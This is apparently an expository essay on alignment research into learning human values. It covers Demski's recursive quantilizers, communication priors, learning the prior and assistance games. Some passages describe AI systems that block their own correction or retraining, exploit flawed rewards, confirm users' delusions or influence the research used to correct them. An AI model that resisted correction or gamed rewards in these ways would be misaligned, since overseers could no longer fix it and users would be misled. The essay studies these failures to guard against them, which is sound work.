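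Theoretical work has also clarified what a learner can recover under each model of human behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer trying out genres. If the learner assumes only that the viewer's average regret eventually disappears, it can work out the viewer's favourite genre, in the simplest case by copying the latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes the other genres, so a streaming service would have little basis for choosing a substitute if the favourite were unavailable.

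Assuming softmax choice gives more information. If $\beta$ is the sharpness of the viewer's choices, then once the viewer's tastes have settled,

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{thriller})}{P(\text{comedy})} = \beta\,\bigl(R(\text{thriller}) - R(\text{comedy})\bigr).$$

Suppose the viewer picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent. The left side is about 1, so thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies if $\beta = 1$, and 0.1 more if $\beta = 10$. If $\beta = -1$, comedies are worth 1 more, and the viewer usually picks the worse option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the rewards under this model if it knows $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards. They also assume that $\beta$ is not negative, which excludes the perfectly mistaken viewer.

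Assistance games also need such assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant should conclude from one action depends on everything the person might have done instead, and thus on the whole human model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance. Over time, the total reward of the human and assistant approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint strategy would achieve. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. However, it specifies an algorithm for the human as well as the assistant, so the guarantee doesn't extend to people who behave differently.

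### What psychology can supply

People infer one another's wishes every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that observation alone cannot provide. Langley and colleagues suggest that data from cognitive science and neuroscience could supply these assumptions, since the data might reveal the biases and priors people use when they judge each other.

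Psychology can narrow down the planner. An experimenter can pay people for correct answers, record their errors and build a model of how they pursue a known goal. But this assumes that the participants wanted the money more than, for example, to finish early, and that they make the same kinds of error outside the laboratory. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) avoids the first assumption by initially testing its model of how people learn one another's values on artificial agents, whose preferences are fixed in advance and therefore known, unlike those of real people.

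Observing the decision-maker's internal reasoning can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his are better. She stays in either way, but an observer who could see her reasoning would know whether she was calculating odds from the cards or studying Bob's manner. Brain data might one day provide similar evidence, but it would be unlabelled, so someone would still have to decide which signals represent what Alice wants and which represent what she believes.

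People's own statements are easier to obtain. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that puts its inferences about a person's preferences into words, which the person can affirm or remove. *Normative assumptions* considers a rule that expressions of regret are always correct. Under this rule, someone who avoids a sword and later says they wanted it would count as having acted against their own preference. The rule also makes simplicity useful again, because if a person's actions match their statements across many variations of the test, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. The rule is short, and *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that normative assumptions can be short even if the values they help to uncover are complicated. But no observation can show that the rule is right.

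Agreement between people is another possible source. *Three anchorings* proposes using people's models of themselves and others, because people very often agree about who is being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A designer who relies on such judgements must still choose whose to use, and under what conditions.

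More psychological data can improve the human model a great deal once someone has decided what counts as evidence of a person's real wishes. That decision has to come from outside the behaviour, and so does the assumption that people are not reliably working against themselves. For example, some people eat cake every evening and regret it every morning. Developers could meta-train a value learner on thousands of them, but the outer loop would need a label for what each person really wanted. Labels from morning interviews would train the system to keep cake out of the house, while labels from evening interviews would train it to order more.

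## Does learning at every level remove the fixed starting point?

Developers could try to make the system learn whether to follow what a person wants while eating cake in the evening or what that person wants in the morning. They could train it on cases in which people have already settled which of someone's conflicting wishes to respect. But that training needs its own loss function and trusted examples, which someone also has to choose.

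### The regress

The general argument has three premises.

1. A system that learns values from feedback does so by a rule, which determines what the feedback is evidence for.
2. If training produced that rule, some further rule turned the training data into it.
3. A finite system has finitely many rules, and its history has a beginning.

The chain therefore ends at something the system did not learn, such as a line of code, an architecture, a prior or a loss function.

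Learning at every level might remove the fixed top level, but it leaves a starting point. A rule that revises itself needs no higher rule to change it, but some version of it has to process the first piece of feedback, and that version can't have come from feedback.

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) describes a series of retreats of this kind. Nobody knows how to write down human values, so researchers propose learning them. Behaviour alone can't identify values, so they propose learning how to learn them, which again requires a prior and a loss function. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new specification problem. According to *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), the steps help partly because a hand-written loss function is more precise than its designer intended. The designer means that good outcomes lie roughly in one direction, but the formula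 places them at exactly one point.

### When an early choice becomes irreversible

Every learner, including a person, starts with something it did not learn, so the regress alone is no reason to reject a value learner. This starting point does little lasting harm if the prior gives weight to every option that matters, if evidence can override its biases, and if people outside the system can retrain it.

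Without outside help, a learner can't recover from excluding the right option, as with the thermostat that gave 12 degrees a weight of zero.

A rule can also block its own correction even when it follows Bayes' rule and gives every possibility some probability. Suppose a thermostat estimates whether an adult or a small child is turning its dial, starting with odds of four to one in favour of an adult. Its model treats a child at play as twice as likely as an adult to turn the dial again within a few minutes. The person at the dial is an adult, who keeps turning it because the house warms slowly. After two repeats the odds are even, and after six they are sixteen to one in favour of a child. The thermostat now ignores the dial, which gives the adult more reason to turn it, and further turns raise the odds of a child again.

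The household can still call an engineer to replace the software, unless the thermostat uses the same rule to decide whether to accept new software. In that case, it will treat the engineer's request as more play, and no one can reverse the early assumption without unplugging the thermostat.

### Learning without a gold standard

Demski wants a learner in which no part is exempt from correction, modeled on how people learn a language. Native speakers make mistakes, so a child who copied everything would learn the mistakes too. Grammar books give rules that usually apply but have exceptions, and people who judge whether a sentence is correct sometimes get it wrong. None of these sources defines correct usage, but nearly everyone learns their native language.

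Such a learner must be able to doubt any piece of feedback. One existing tool is *virtual evidence*, in which a person says how strongly something counts as evidence and leaves the conclusion to the learner. If the learner starts at even odds and someone's label favours "cat" over "dog" by nine to one, the odds become nine to one for "cat". Later evidence that favours "dog" by 27 to one makes them three to one for "dog". This handles weak feedback, but not feedback whose meaning is uncertain. Demski also wants the learner to be able to learn that a person's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means bad and sometimes only unusual.

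If the meaning of feedback is open to revision, no fixed loss function can be fully right, including one that scores ways of interpreting feedback. So the learner has to learn at every level. The levels are endless and can't all be taught separately, so what it learns at one level has to carry over to others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

People should also be able to criticise how a system reached an answer, which Demski calls *process-level feedback*. This could help with the faulty counter that gave a reward of 10 for useless work. An agent that predicts its reward as accurately as possible will conclude that the reward is whatever the counter shows. No reward can count against that conclusion, because it predicts the rewards accurately. A person who could inspect the agent's reasoning could still mark it as wrong.

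In a 2021 review of the agenda, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman object that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. They add that a learner that can criticise itself would still depend heavily on its initial prior, and that two such learners might reach different conclusions about the same norms.

### Why deleting one bad hypothesis is not enough

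In a Bayesian learner, process-level feedback would be feedback about hypotheses. The obvious way to use it, deleting any hypothesis that a person rejects, has a perverse effect.

Suppose a learner has several accounts of what a user wants. Two of them, with weights of 0.3 each, assume that people want whatever they click on. The rest have a total weight of 0.4. A person inspects the first clicking account, $h_1$, and rejects it. The learner sets its weight to zero and rescales the others:

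$$p(h \mid \text{not } h_1) = \frac{p(h)}{1 - p(h_1)}.$$

The second clicking account rises from 0.30 to 0.43, even though the same objection applies to it. Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. Programs that begin with the same lines form a branch. Deleting one program lowers the total weight of its branch but raises the weight of every surviving program in it.

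A further hypothesis about the branch would solve this. Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.1 to the clicking assumption being bad, and expects people to reject 90 per cent of accounts built on a bad assumption and 10 per cent of those built on a good one. A single rejection then raises the probability that the assumption is bad to 0.5, which also counts against the second account. This repeats the two-level Bayesian calculation and has the same weakness, because people's feedback now applies to the accounts but not to the hypotheses used to judge them. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that those hypotheses are just as likely to be harmful.

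Demski would like hypotheses at all levels to be evaluated in light of one another, but this seems to conflict with Bayes' rule. Under that rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only according to how well each predicted it. In Demski's learner, an observation might strengthen hypothesis A, and if A implies that the reasoning in B is bad, B would lose weight even if it had predicted the observation perfectly. The learner's trust in A could also depend on what A implies about itself. Demski says it is unclear how such updates should work. Someone could write all these connections into one enormous joint prior and apply Bayes' rule to that, but the joint prior would then be the exempt level.

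### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's attempt at a working design starts from the *quantilizer*, a way of choosing between options without fully trusting the function that ranks them. It needs a value function $V$, a distribution $S$ over options that people consider fairly safe, and a fraction $q$. It ranks the options in $S$ by $V$ and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. An ordinary optimizer would take the top-ranked option, which may rank so high only because $V$ is wrong about it.

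If a random option from $S$ leads to catastrophe with probability $c$, the quantilizer's choice does so with probability at most

$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

In the worst case, all the catastrophic options are in the top fraction $q$, so they make up $c/q$ of it. If $c$ is one in 10,000 and $q$ is 1 per cent, the risk is at most 1 per cent.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), also by Demski, uses this method to choose whole question-answering systems. Besides answering ordinary questions, each system can propose a value function for judging other systems and a safe distribution to draw them from. The procedure has four steps.

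1. People supply a first safe distribution over systems and a loss function that scores systems by people's feedback, taken literally.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution over systems.
3. Two systems, drawn independently from the new distribution, supply the next value function and the next safe distribution, and the quantilizer runs again.
4. Step 3 repeats until another round changes nothing.

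Systems in later rounds should interpret feedback more intelligently, using context and people's comments. But feedback taken literally in the opening round can still eliminate a system that would later have explained it away. The design also corrects a flaw in the *Learning Normativity* version, where malicious initial systems could choose innocent-looking successors with hidden bugs and then disappear, so that criticism of the final systems would never reach the malicious ones.

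Much stays fixed even with learning at every level. Every round uses the same quantilizing step, and people choose the first distribution, the first loss function and the form that a system can take. Demski leaves open whether $q$ is fixed or learned. In the practical version, a trained model also replaces each round's distribution with an approximation that takes less compute, so the model's inductive bias can enter at every round.

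Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. If each round's output became the next round's safe distribution, the bound after $k$ rounds would be $c/q^k$. With the numbers above, the bound reaches 1 after two rounds and guarantees nothing. Demski hopes that later systems will be better at recognising catastrophes, and suggests allowing only small changes in each round and requiring every round to halve the risk. The total risk would then be at most twice the risk of the first round. But the systems themselves estimate the risk, so one bad estimate could make the whole scheme fail.

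Many other value systems are as coherent as the intended one and would persist just as well from round to round. If a random draw is more likely to land on one of those than on the intended one, $c$ is larger than $q$ and the bound is useless from the start. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong foundation.

### Can people teach the higher levels?

Feedback at the first level is about an action, feedback at the second is about a value function, and feedback at the third is about how the system learns value functions. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Rohin Shah, whose team ran the learned-planner experiment, questioned whether people could give useful feedback at much higher levels.

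Demski answered that the system must be able to use feedback at any level, but people need not supply it at every level. A correction to a third-level judgement is also an example of how to judge third-level judgements, which is a fourth-level skill. Because one compact system must work at every level, a change that improves its work at one level should affect the others. Advice about handling uncertainty, for example, applies at every level. If people can't keep more than five levels in mind, the system should work out what they would say if they had better memories.

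This relies on the system generalizing well where nobody can check it. The network that Zhu and colleagues trained on earlier datasets extrapolated well to some unfamiliar priors but badly to others, which is weak support for trusting a sixth level that nobody has taught.

Higher levels might be easier to learn because a few principles there cover many cases. But there are more possible rules for judging rules than there are rules, and the number of options may look small only because people can't tell similar principles apart. The effects of one action are also usually easier to foresee than the effects of adopting an ethical system.

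Shah also raised a dilemma about the order of feedback. If order matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad interpretation of everything that follows. If it doesn't, the system's interpretation can't improve over time. Demski proposed restarting training from scratch whenever new feedback arrives. The system would first interpret all the feedback literally, then reinterpret all of it in later rounds with better understanding. Demski conceded that constant restarts would be impractical and offered them as an ideal to approximate. Shah still thought the first few pieces of feedback might lock in the interpretation, and the two didn't resolve the question. Restarting does remove the advantage of early feedback, but it doesn't help if the feedback as a whole is misleading when taken literally.

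They also disagreed about whether all this is necessary. Shah suggested that a simple assumption such as softmax choice may be good enough for training, because the trained system can learn to interpret people more subtly than the formula used to train it. Demski expects any fixed formula to fail eventually. Softmax choice, for example, implies that people's most common action is the one they value most, which is wrong when mistakes are more common than correct choices.

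### Treating feedback as a message

Demski's design has no built-in assumption that people give feedback to tell the system something. John Wentworth starts from that assumption in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). In the main example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and Bob has to guess which. She can send only one of three messages.

| Message | Taken literally | Allowing for Alice's choice |
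|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Red circle | Red circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, equally likely | Red triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three | Blue square |

Bob reasons that if Alice had the circle, she would have said it was round, so "red" must mean the triangle. In general, he starts from the literal reading $P_0$ and updates on the fact that Alice chose her message $M$ to make him believe the truth $X$:

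$$P_{k+1}(X \mid M) \propto P\bigl(M \text{ maximizes } P_k(X \mid M) \,\big|\, X\bigr)\; P_0(X \mid M).$$

Here the readings stop changing after one step. A value learner could interpret ratings and instructions the same way, using a rough model of a real person in place of the perfectly rational Alice. It could even treat its own source code as a message, and if the code contained a bug, it might recognise that the programmer had meant something else. Wentworth expects a "basin of convergence", a range of starting points close enough to the right one for the system to correct the remaining errors.

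A self-consistent reading can still be a poor one. Suppose Bob takes both "round" and "red" to mean the circle, and "not a pipe" to mean the triangle or the square. Alice can then do no better than follow the same code, so the formula is satisfied, but Bob will confuse the triangle with the square half the time. Whether the two end up with this code or the better one depends on where they start.

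Demski objected that the approach builds in one model of communication, which the system could never get beyond. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory of how a system could move beyond its initial model. But if everything is open to reinterpretation, including the model of communication, a system that starts outside the basin has no fixed assumption to rely on.

### Taking the prior from people

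Also in 2020, Paul Christiano proposed *learning the prior*, an approach meant to end the regress at human judgement, since it must end somewhere. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled set $D$ stands on snow, but some in the new set stand on grass. A neural network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", which fits $D$ perfectly. A person would find it far more plausible that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves.

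The method searches for written instructions $z$ that maximize

$$\log p_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p_H(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $p_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions $z$, and $p_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they would give to label $y$ for photo $x$ if they assumed the instructions were true. Both sets of instructions explain the labels in $D$ equally well, so the preference between them depends only on $p_H(z)$. If people consider the description of the dog a thousand times as plausible as the one about white pixels, the odds are a thousand to one in its favor.

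Networks learn to imitate these human judgements, since people could not rate every candidate. People then use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photos, and a network learns from that sample to label the rest, so it never has to extend a pattern from snow to grass by itself. Its inductive bias still affects how it labels kinds of photos too rare to appear in the sample.

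Demski doubts that human judgement is a good enough place to stop, because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. A more practical obstacle is that people must be able to understand $z$. Written instructions containing everything a vision model knows would be enormously long, and it is unclear how they would explain something like protein folding. Barnes suggests that $z$ could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. But someone could label a snow detector as a husky detector without making the network less accurate on $D$. To catch this, people would have to notice that the dog's ears and tail don't affect the result.

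The idea has since moved closer to research on how networks work internally. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) quotes Barnes as saying that no version she knew of seemed likely to work. It also reports that Christiano had come to expect $z$ to resemble the structure of an ordinarily trained network. Finding $z$ would then amount to explaining such a network in human terms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists the idea among possible ways to go beyond better human feedback.

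*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) tests a limited setup related to learning at every level. One language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another, keeping versions that earn more reward. The second model's weights stay the same, so what the system learns is in readable text. In one of three test settings, a deliberately flawed reward favoured confirming users' delusions, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions described this strategy explicitly, while a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning seldom mentioned it in its written reasoning. Deleting the harmful instructions generally reduced the bad behaviour and improved performance on the real goal.

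In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Sometimes remaining instructions that looked harmless, such as advice to use words like "quantum", still led the model to confirm delusions. And if the model already exploits the flawed reward unprompted, that behavior may not appear in the instructions. The instructions contain only what the system learned beyond its existing biases, which remain in the weights.

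### Replacing the rule from outside

When a learner revises itself, it uses its current rule to judge what counts as an improvement. People who edit its instructions or replace its rule don't have to use that standard. An engineer can add 12 degrees to the thermostat's list, which no Bayesian update could do, and can do so for a reason the thermostat can't represent. The engineer also starts from unlearned assumptions, but they are different from the thermostat's.

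Shah would rather rely on this kind of revision than look for one method that works at any level of ability. Developers would notice when a method fails, repair it and continue. For example, a system could act freely only in situations on an approved list and use a safe default everywhere else, while people extended the list over time. Shah adds that people must still be able to fix the system once they find the problem, which rules out a system that behaves well only until it can resist correction.

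Demski worries that developers may not know how capable their system is. A language model that imitates many people can be more capable than it appears when imitating any one of them, so tests designed for its apparent ability could fail. A system slightly cleverer than any human, with slightly wrong values, might also influence the research used to decide how to correct it. Shah replies that developers can inspect the system's reasoning and test it in hypothetical situations before using it, and that a flaw that survived these checks would probably have little effect.

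Demski's ideal of restarting training on all the feedback also requires someone outside the system to discard the old version. A system that could block the restart would keep its first interpretation of the feedback and use it to evaluate every later complaint.
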